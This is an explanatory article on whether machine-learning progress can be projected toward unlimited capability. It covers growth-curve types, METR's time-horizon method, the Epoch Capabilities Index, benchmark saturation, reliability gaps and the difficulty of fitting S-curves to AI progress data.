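# Can progress in machine learning be projected to unlimited capability?

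## What does it mean to project machine learning progress without limit?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program acquires its abilities from examples rather than from rules a programmer writes. Researchers track its progress with measures such as test scores, prediction errors, the length of the tasks a system can finish, and the amount of computing used to build it. Several of these measures have followed fairly regular trends for years, and forecasters extend those trends to estimate what AI will be able to do. Some forecasters look a year or two ahead, while others extend the trends to abilities far beyond any human's. Some of the formulas in use, taken literally, reach infinity on a definite date.

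*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) contains a typical projection. It starts from a doubling of AI capabilities every seven months and arrives at systems roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, by 2030. The arithmetic is correct, since 5,000 is a little over twelve doublings, which take about seven years at that rate. But "5,000 times more capable" has no definite meaning unless the paper specifies which quantity increased. Task length would be a definite measure, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the length of software tasks AI agents could complete doubled roughly every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The calculation also includes no reason for the doubling to last until 2030 or to stop then, and continuing it to 2040 gives a factor of about 700 million.

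### How developers train and measure a model

The systems on these charts are mostly neural networks, which are large collections of simple calculating units loosely inspired by nerve cells. The units sit in layers and pass numbers to one another through connections, each of which has a strength, or weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes training as giving the network examples and adjusting the weights when it makes mistakes. A language model is given stretches of text and has to predict the next token, a word or a piece of one. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They call this stage pretraining and its product a base model. In post-training, they refine the base model with selected examples and with rewards for good answers. Since the start of 2025, a growing share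 of the improvement has come from post-training and from letting models calculate for longer on each answer.

Compute is the amount of calculation that developers use to train or run a model, and data are the examples it learns from. Algorithms are the methods, such as the layout of the network and the procedure for adjusting its weights. Better algorithms achieve the same result with less compute. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), cites estimates that the compute needed to match a landmark image-recognition program from 2012 has fallen by a factor of about three each year. Forecasters therefore multiply the gains from hardware and algorithms to calculate the growth in "effective compute". For example, twice the hardware running a method three times as efficient gives six times the effective compute.

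The most direct measure of a base model is its prediction error on text that was not in its training data. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The error, or loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69; at one quarter, the loss would be 1.39.

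OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a blog post by the company's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports this number, also called log-perplexity, as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. It has now dropped below 0.8. That is a fall of about a fifth from the model behind the first ChatGPT to models with what Pachocki calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. The number cannot fall forever, because text is partly unpredictable. In the passages that Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reproduces, Pachocki does not expect a loss of 0 and does not know where the floor lies.

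A benchmark is a fixed, scored set of questions or tasks. Benchmarks come closer to measuring what people want from AI, but they quickly stop being useful. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (2025) describes a cycle in which models soon ace a test and somebody writes a harder one, but nobody can compare the new scores with the old ones, which leaves only short, separate records of progress.

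### What "unlimited" can stand for

Extrapolation means extending a pattern in past data to values or dates outside those data. It is riskier than estimating between two known points because no data beyond the known range constrain the curve. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that scores on MMLU, a broad academic exam for language models, rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024. A straight line through those two points passes the maximum possible score of 100% during 2025.

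One way round this is to choose a measure with no top value. A time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, can in principle be an hour or a century. But a measure that has a top value can also be converted into one that doesn't. *more on progress in image recognition* (2017) did this for six sets of test images by plotting the negative logarithm of the error rate. In base 10, errors of 10%, 1% and 0.1% become 1, 2 and 3, and the scale has no upper limit, even though accuracy only goes from 90% to 99% to 99.9% and can never pass 100%. A forecaster therefore can't tell from a measure's lack of a top value whether ability will keep rising, or whether the later gains will matter to anyone.

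People also call progress unlimited when they expect it to stop, but only at a very high level. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord notes that growth might level off many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above its starting point. This is an empirical claim, so it needs evidence about where the ceiling is. It is also weaker than the word "unlimited" suggests. Genewein and colleagues point out that AI could be far beyond human level without being omnipotent, and that nobody can be certain it would cure ageing or upload human brains.

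The boldest reading is that the quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, and Ord uses the word only in this mathematical sense. The curve has a vertical asymptote at that date and passes every finite level before it. Ord doubts that anyone working in the field believes this will literally happen. They expect the formula to stop matching reality before that date, much as physicists take a singularity in a model as a sign that something outside the model must take over. But they do believe that a formula of this kind could fit for a short time and still cover an enormous range of ability.

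Arguments about AI often switch between these readings. Showing that no machine can have infinite capability rules out the singularity, but the limit could still be a million times higher than the capability of today's systems.

### Four curves with the same beginning

Much of the difference between forecasts comes from the choice of curve. The four curves in the table all equal 1 in year 0 and about 2 in year 1, so a forecaster with only those two observations could not choose among them.

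| Curve | Formula (t in years) | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 20 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 + t | 2 | 6 | 11 | 21 | passes every level, slowly |
| Exponential | 2^t | 2 | 32 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | passes every level, but is finite at every date |
| Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 2^(−t)) | 1.998 | 31 | 506 | 999 | flattens just under 1,000 |
| Hyperbolic | 1 / (1 − t/2) | 2 | none | none | none | becomes infinite at year 2 |

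The linear curve gains the same amount every year, while the exponential doubles every year. The hyperbolic curve also doubles, but each doubling takes half as long as the one before: a year, then six months, then three. Infinitely many of these doublings fit into two years, and beyond that date the formula gives negative numbers and has no meaning. A curve with no ceiling can still grow slowly. The linear curve reaches 1,000 in year 999, the exponential just before year 10, and the hyperbolic less than a day before the end of year 2.

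Ord shows that one equation covers most of this. Let A be the capability of a system and let its rate of growth be

dA/dt = k × A^r

where k sets the pace and r sets how strongly present capability feeds further growth. With r = 0, growth is linear. With r = 1 it is exponential, and with any r above 1 it is hyperbolic (the curve in the table has r = 2 and k = ½). The logistic curve needs one more term. Its growth rate is kA − kA²/K, where K is the ceiling. With K at 1,000 and A at 1, the subtracted part is a thousandth of the main part, far too small to notice in real measurements. By the time A reaches 500 it has cut growth to half of what the exponential would give, and at 1,000 it cancels growth altogether. Hence the resemblance in the table's early years: at year 5 the exponential and the logistic differ by about 3%.

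Charts of AI progress often have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances represent equal multiplications, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. An exponential curve is a straight line on this axis because it multiplies by the same factor each year (log(2^t) = t × log 2). The linear curve bends towards the horizontal, and the hyperbolic curve bends upwards until it is vertical. The logistic curve is straight for most of its rise and then goes flat. A straight line on a chart of AI progress can therefore mean growth by a constant amount or exponential growth, depending on whether the axis is ordinary or logarithmic.

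### Extending a trend, or modelling what drives it

The simplest way to forecast is to extend the past trend without modelling its causes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale, finds that the best models improve by 0.55 units a year (about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5), and extends that line to around 4.4 units in October 2028. The paper acknowledges that this projection ignores what drives progress. Something might slow the trend, or AI systems might speed it up by contributing to AI research. Sarma and colleagues still see real merit in the approach because it rests on observed data and because similar methods did reasonably well with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. But the approach assumes that the trend will continue, so it will miss both breakthroughs and plateaus.

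The alternative is to model what drives the trend. Genewein and colleagues split the growth of effective compute into three factors. Each year, hardware gives about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, spending on compute grows about 2.5-fold, and algorithms become about 3 times as efficient. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. Ten more years at that rate would multiply effective compute by 10 billion. Splitting up the trend makes it possible to change one factor and see the effect. If spending stopped growing, hardware and algorithms alone would still, on their estimate, cut the cost of the compute for a fixed workload at least fourfold a year, or about a millionfold over the decade.

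The same account of the drivers is compatible with all four curves in the table, because it leaves open how much ability the extra compute produces. If each further step in ability takes ten times the effective compute of the last, exponential growth in compute yields only linear growth in ability. If ability rises in proportion to compute, it also grows exponentially. If AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, growth could become hyperbolic for a while, though Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to turn any such curve into an S-curve long before the singularity.

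Driver-based forecasts also have problems. Some estimate when computers will match the human brain, but Sarma and colleagues object that estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, so modest changes in the assumptions move the forecast date by decades. The factors 1.5, 2.5 and 3 are also past trends themselves, so multiplying them forward is still extrapolation, in this case of the drivers.

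Some forecasts fall between the two methods. *Projecting compute trends*, by Epoch AI, a research group that keeps records of AI models, projects training compute over 70 years. It assumes that the fast recent trend, a doubling about every six months, will last another 8 to 18 years and then slow to the pace of Moore's law. The timing of that change greatly affects the result. If Moore's law means a doubling every two years, a switch after 8 years leaves compute about 2 million times higher at year 18, compared with about 69 billion times higher if the fast trend continues until then.

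Projecting AI progress far ahead requires deciding what to measure, what curve it follows and what drives it, and experts disagree about each. On what to measure, Ord argues in a 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, that even if METR's trend in task length continues perfectly, nobody knows what length corresponds to artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most human cognitive work.

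Researchers disagree about which curve best describes the same data. METR interprets its measurements since 2019 as exponential growth. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's data and found that the steepest point had already passed. On the day their paper came out, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that stayed on the exponential trend, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026). Those results are strong evidence against that particular logistic curve, but weaker evidence against the paper's broader claim that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, because Ge, Bastani and Bastani had not presented the curve as a rigorous forecast.

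Ord observes that part of the early growth in compute came from companies spending more and redirecting existing chip capacity to AI, which they cannot do indefinitely. Pachocki, by contrast, points to AI's growing contribution to its own development as a reason progress could continue.

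## Which measures of AI ability can keep rising?

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions that experts in more than 100 fields wrote to test AI models. Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, in *Humanity's Last Exam*, and reported that the best model answered 8% of the full set correctly. By that October the leading systems had reached about 25%, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, using tools, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The score has risen by an average of three percentage points a month since January 2025. At that pace it would reach 100% in about August 2027.

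Percentages are also hard to interpret near both ends of the range. The exam's makers removed questions that the best models of the time could answer, as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) points out. The first scores were therefore bound to be low. Near the top, mistakes in a benchmark's own answers can keep even a perfect model below 100%. The increase from 8% to 74% shows that models became much better at these questions. But once several models score close to the maximum, the exam can't show whether one is slightly or vastly more able than the others.

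Two widely used scales, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, have no maximum. The Epoch index combines the scores from many tests into one number.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues, most of them at METR, assembled 170 tasks, mainly in software. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One of the long tasks, speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies 30-fold, takes 8 hours.

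METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed them on most of these tasks. Their more than 800 attempts took 2,529 hours in total. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would (for times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is 2.5). Researchers estimated the time for 21 tasks that had no usable timings. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers counted each attempt as a success or a failure.

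Models succeed less often on longer tasks. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fit a logistic curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the logarithm of the human time, t:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log h − log t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. When t equals h, the right side is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other fitted number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

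Suppose a model has h = 120 minutes and β = 1. The equation then simplifies to p = 120 / (120 + t), which gives 80% for a 30-minute task, 50% for a two-hour task and 20% for an eight-hour task. The model's 80% time horizon is therefore 30 minutes. A March 2026 note by METR gives the horizon for any success rate p as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). If β were ½, the 50% horizon would still be two hours, but the 80% horizon would be seven and a half minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizons of real models were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

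A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents (models that act through tools) are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

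### How fast the horizon has grown, and how precisely anyone knows

Kwa and colleagues estimated the doubling time for 2019 to early 2025 at 207 days, or about seven months, with a confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and recalculated the trend. The doubling time was 196 days over the whole period, but 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Long projections depend heavily on which period is used. Over five years, doubling every 207 days multiplies the horizon by about 450, while doubling every 89 days multiplies it by about 1.5 million.

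The horizons of individual models are much less certain than the trend. The first four rows below come from METR's January release, and the last comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
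| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

METR estimates the length of task at which a model fails half the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, the upper limit of that estimate is 13 times the lower limit. METR needs tasks that the model fails to make the estimate, and this model solved some of the hardest in the suite. None of the tasks takes longer than 30 hours. Only 31 take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those.

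With so few hard tasks, small choices in the analysis can change the estimate considerably. METR calculated in its March note that the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to about 7 if the analysis leaves out publicly available tasks. If the model is instead treated as having solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon drops to 9 hours, even though its record is better. This happens because the model had occasionally failed very easy tasks, and fitting a single curve to those failures had made it shallower, which pushed the 50% point towards longer tasks.

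The human times add their own error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with that uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between human testers would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. If the horizon doubles every four months, this would shift a forecast date by about five months, which is small compared with the effect of choosing the wrong growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger testers, which might bias the growth rate itself.

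By May 2026 METR was warning that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer tasks, though METR had to estimate how long they would take people. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. A working month of 167 hours is about two doublings beyond a week, so a model would reach it during 2027 if that trend continued. Kwa and colleagues (2025) had projected that models would reach a month between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

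### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins many tests

Researchers rarely give an old model and a new one the same tests, so the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) compares them indirectly, using the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. If models A and B took one test, and models B and C took another, B's results link the two tests and let researchers compare A with C. The paper does this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once, using 1,324 scores.

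The method assumes that one number, C, describes a model's capability and one number, D, describes a benchmark's difficulty. The model's expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where α is a slope for each benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With α = 1, a model one unit higher scores 73%, two units higher 88% and three units higher 95%. A computer program searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores.

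Many sets of values fit equally well. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves C − D unchanged, and doubling them all while halving every α leaves the predicted scores unchanged. The paper therefore fixes the scale by convention, giving WinoGrande, an early test of common-sense reading, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Epoch AI rescales the numbers for its published index, on which the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, the group gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra, which is about four months of progress at that rate.

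C has no maximum, but measuring it requires tests that models sometimes fail. If a model scored 100% on every benchmark, the formula would fit better and better as C increased, so the scores alone could not determine C. The index can therefore keep rising only while people keep writing harder tests. The newest benchmarks also give poor estimates at first because almost every model scores near zero on them. According to the paper, its method may make these benchmarks look harder than they are.

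### Are equal steps equal gains in ability?

Warming a given quantity of water by 10 degrees Celsius takes about the same amount of heat at any starting temperature. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no comparable scale, on which equal differences in score represent equal differences in ability. Benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. If Lewis is right, a chart alone can't show whether AI ability is accelerating or slowing, because that requires comparing the sizes of improvements.

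*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that C rises linearly, by 0.55 units a year, and that the formula e^(3.69C − 4.58) predicts METR's horizons in minutes fairly well. The formula gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5, close to METR's own measurements. Each 0.55-unit rise in C multiplies the predicted horizon by 7.6, so the same models, over the same years, have made linear progress on one scale and exponential progress on the other. Neither is the true shape of progress in ability, because the spacing of C depends on the S-shaped curve that the paper assumed, and the spacing of the horizon depends on how human time relates to difficulty.

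The second relationship can be partly checked. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. It estimates each task's difficulty from which models solved it, and estimates from the data how difficulty changes with task length, rather than assuming that every doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Progress from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The paper's method also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's did.

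When Nguyen and Fithian plotted their estimates of ability without converting them to minutes, the result was almost identical to METR's original line. They don't dispute that the measured horizon has grown exponentially, but they warn about longer tasks. Beyond 30 hours, difficulty may rise slowly or steeply with length, and there isn't enough data to tell which, so a projection to horizons of years has to assume how difficulty rises.

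The problem of units also affects claims about acceleration. METR investigated how much Anthropic's AI systems speed up the company's own research. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises the finding as capabilities advancing about twice as fast since October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3. The comparison uses a capability index similar to ECI, and it is good evidence that the index is rising faster. But it shows that ability itself is growing twice as fast only if a point near the top of the index represents the same gain as a point lower down.

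### Tidy tasks and few human testers

All of METR's original tasks come with clear instructions and a result that a computer can check, but real work often lacks both. Lee notes that people sometimes don't know which task needs doing, change their goals along the way, and disagree afterwards about whether the work was good. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are so unrealistic, and the sample of human testers so small and biased, that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers.

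Kwa and colleagues had already tested part of this objection. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. This supports using the measured rate of improvement while distrusting the measured level of ability, but the support is limited because even the messiest tasks in the suite were scored automatically.

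The choice of human testers affects the level too. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer on some of METR's own software repairs than the people who maintained the code. The models' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict. A two-hour horizon is thus closer to two hours of work by a newcomer than by someone who knows the project. Only 286 of the 558 human attempts on the longer sets of tasks succeeded, and the human times come from those successes alone. ErnestScribbler calculates that accounting for the failures would raise the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, so some flaws in the human data understate AI ability.

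The November update includes some tasks that a program can't grade. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff did not consider any of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving at test design, however. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These ratings show improvement, but they can't be used to calculate a doubling time.

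### Horizons inside AI companies

The most direct check is AI's performance on work that companies need. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the writer Naam compares benchmark horizons with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, he puts the horizon on real research tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment because some failures may have come from ambiguous or impossible requests, or from faults in the tools the AI used.

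Naam estimated the matching benchmark horizons from ECI scores, using a rule of thumb that five points double the 80% horizon. His estimates were 33 times the real figure for OpenAI and 41 times the real figure for Google, which implies estimates of roughly nine hours and six hours. METR's comparison of contractors and maintainers had led forecasters to expect a gap of up to about tenfold. Allowing for a tenfold gap still leaves a factor of three or four.

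A fixed gap would have little effect on a long projection. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the horizon doubles every four months, real work follows the same curve as the benchmark, about 20 months later. Naam acknowledges that exponential growth quickly makes up such differences. His more serious claim is that the gap is widening. He bases this on OpenAI's 80% horizon, which grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict.

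OpenAI's own account, *Research acceleration*, seems at first to contradict him. It estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. METR's formula converts these rates into rough horizons if each task is assumed to take the logarithmic midpoint of its band (2.8 or 5.7 hours). The 50% horizon then rises from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 15 minutes, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16.

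Two points are weak evidence for a curve, and the 80% figures lie well outside the two bands. Still, the calculation shows how the two accounts could both be right. Agents became much better at long tasks but remained unreliable at short ones, so the curve became shallower. But on METR's benchmark, the 50% and 80% horizons grew at nearly the same rate. If they have grown at different rates in real work, a forecaster has to decide which one matters before extrapolating either.

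Newsroom America reports that people disagree about how to interpret the difference between METR's tasks and OpenAI's. The kind of work clearly accounts for some of the difference, since OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

### Reliability

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% success is a low standard, since few employers would accept work that fails half the time. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon, in the worked example above from two hours at 50% to 73 seconds at 99%. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. It expects the trend at higher reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, but it has not measured this.

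In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google tested reliability on 544 questions that are easy for people, built from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues counted a question as passed only if the model was right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants, the average for those five models fell to 86%, so the failure rate rose from about 3% to 14%.

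Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning time helped far less there than with text. Kelly and colleagues conclude that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and miss its worst. Because the questions came from earlier failures, the 14% is not an estimate of how often models fail at easy tasks in general. It does show that systems with record scores on expert exams still have weaknesses on tasks where people have few, and that time horizons can rise while these weaknesses remain.

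### What an infinite time horizon would mean

A time horizon could become infinite simply because the test ran out of hard tasks, even if the model's ability were still limited. If a model succeeded at every task in METR's suite, the fitted curve would place no upper limit on h, just as perfect scores place none on C.

A more meaningful version is a model whose chance of success never drops below 50%, however long the task. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) offers a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of ruining a task in each minute of its length, measured by how long the task takes a human. If the agent succeeds at half of all two-hour tasks, it will succeed at a quarter of four-hour tasks and an eighth of six-hour tasks. In this model, the horizon is infinite only if the chance of an unrecoverable mistake is exactly zero, but an agent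 with a roughly 1 in 290,000 chance of failing in each hour would still have a horizon of 100 working years, or about 200,000 hours.

An AI could have an infinite time horizon without having infinite ability. People carry out projects that last for decades by noticing and correcting their mistakes. An AI that did this as well as a competent engineer, and succeeded at least half the time on projects of every length, would have no finite 50% horizon but would be only about as able as the engineer. In forecasting models where the horizon reaches infinity on a definite date, that date might therefore mark when AI matches people at long projects, without a sudden leap beyond them.

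Measuring tasks by how long they take people also has a limit. A 40-year career contains about 80,000 working hours, which is 11 doublings above a working week. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would grow from a week to a career in a little over three years. No single person could complete a longer task, so METR would have to estimate how long a succession of people would need. It could not combine short tasks into a longer one, because by its definition a thousand separate one-hour maths problems are still one-hour tasks. A problem that no person or team could ever solve has no human completion time, so the scale could not measure an AI's success at it.

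## Can past data show whether a curve will level off?

Growth slows as a quantity approaches a ceiling. In principle, a forecaster could look for that slowdown in existing measurements and work out where the ceiling is, but the slowdown is tiny until the quantity is quite close to it.

Take again the exponential that starts at 1 and doubles every period, and the logistic curve with the same start and a ceiling of 1,000. After five periods, measurements with an error of 5% still can't separate the two. Higher ceilings stay hidden for longer:

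| Ceiling | After 5 periods | After 10 periods | After 15 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31.0 | 506 | 970 |
| 10,000 | 31.9 | 929 | 7,662 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.0 | 1,023 | 31,728 |
| None | 32 | 1,024 | 32,768 |

The logistic curve with ceiling K equals the exponential 2^t divided by 1 + (2^t − 1)/K, so the relative gap between the two is roughly the present level divided by the ceiling. At a level of 32, the gap is 3% if the ceiling is 1,000 and 0.003% if it is a million. With 5% errors, a single measurement can't reveal a ceiling more than about 20 times the present level. Many measurements help less than one might hope, because the forecaster has to estimate the growth rate from the same points, and slightly slower growth without a ceiling can look like slightly faster growth with one.

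Errors in AI measurements are much larger than 5%. For example, METR's interval for GPT-5's time horizon runs from 2 to 8 hours. When a logistic curve is halfway to its ceiling, its value is half that of the exponential that matches its early growth, so a model with an interval that wide could lie on either curve.

### Experience with fitted S-curves

In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Debecker and Modis (1994) fitted some 35,000 S-curves to simulated data. Their rule of thumb is that if the points cover at least half of the curve's range, and each is accurate to within 10%, the error in the fitted ceiling will be under 20% with 90% confidence. This is useful to a company whose product has already reached half its eventual sales, but less useful for long projections, because a quantity at half its ceiling can only double once more. A forecaster also can't tell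 whether the points cover half the curve without already knowing the ceiling.

Fitted ceilings also tend to be too low. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, draws on 22 years of practice and at least 15,000 fits. He warns that fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as the data allow, and that noisy data make this worse. To compensate, he fits each curve several times with different weights on the points and keeps the highest reasonable ceiling. Even so, his forecast for American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. When the fitted ceiling is too low, a forecaster may also think the curve has passed its halfway point when it hasn't.

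Modis would fit an S-curve only where there is reason to expect one, because something multiplies and competes for a limited resource. Epidemics qualify, since infected people infect others until few remain to infect. In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) fitted a model of this kind, with a lockdown included, to Spain's COVID-19 cases up to 29 March 2020. The model matched those cases well, but its 95% range for the future included both flattening and continued exponential growth, and it gave only a 26% chance that cases would peak under the lockdown. Cases peaked around 18 April. This doesn't refute the forecast, because an outcome with a 26% chance is not surprising and the government had tightened the lockdown on 30 March.

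A bend in the curve did not prove that a peak was coming either. In the model, infections grow exponentially before a lockdown, and afterwards the growth rate gradually settles to a new value, which can be positive or negative. With one set of values that Castro and colleagues estimated from the Spanish data, the doubling time lengthens from about 1.7 days to about 31 days. On a chart that looks like levelling off, but infections are still growing exponentially. When the researchers generated perfect data from these values and fitted the model again, the predictions still varied widely. The fit gave a 3% chance that the lockdown would stop the growth, although the values used to generate the data ruled that out.

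A ceiling fitted to AI progress has even less support than one fitted to an epidemic, because epidemiologists know roughly how infections multiply, while AI forecasters have no agreed equation for how ability grows.

### A levelling-off curve for METR's data

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve is steepest on 6 June 2025, the point where a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's horizons at the time as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released that April, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The midpoint is therefore around 100 minutes, and the ceiling is roughly double that, a little over three hours.

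METR's researchers had fitted a logistic curve themselves, and its steepest point was far in the future. They explain that such results can differ so much because small differences in the data points lead to very different estimates of the ceiling when the data cover only the left side of the curve.

Ge and colleagues compared curves by mean squared error, the average of the squared distances between the curve and the measurements. Their logistic curve scored 27 and METR's exponential scored 340. With horizons measured in minutes, these scores correspond to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes.

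Much of that advantage comes from measuring errors in minutes. If a curve gives GPT-3.5 a horizon of 5 minutes, when Lee puts it at about 30 seconds, the curve is wrong by a factor of ten, but the squared error is only about 20. If the same curve puts GPT-5 just 10% below its measured 137 minutes, the squared error is 188. A fit in minutes or hours therefore depends almost entirely on the latest models. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon instead, so an error of a factor of two counts equally at 30 seconds and at two hours. That suits the question of whether the horizon has kept growing by a constant factor since 2019, but it puts METR's curve at a disadvantage in a comparison scored in minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

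The logistic curve also has an extra number to adjust, a ceiling, in addition to the starting level and growth rate that an exponential has. With an extremely high ceiling, it is practically an exponential. If both curves are fitted to minimise the same error, the best logistic curve will therefore fit the points used at least as closely as the best exponential, and usually more closely. A better test is to fit both curves to the early points and see which one predicts the later points more accurately. Ge and colleagues say they had too few models for that test.

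Their second argument starts from a cause. Since OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, developers have trained "reasoning models" to work through a problem in steps before answering. Ge and colleagues treat reasoning as a separate technology that multiplies the ability of the base model:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The two γ's are constants. Base ability and reasoning ability each follow their own S-curve over time, and reasoning ability counts as zero for models that lack it. In the fit, base ability grows fastest on 21 November 2024 and reasoning ability on 6 June 2026. The combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then falls below it.

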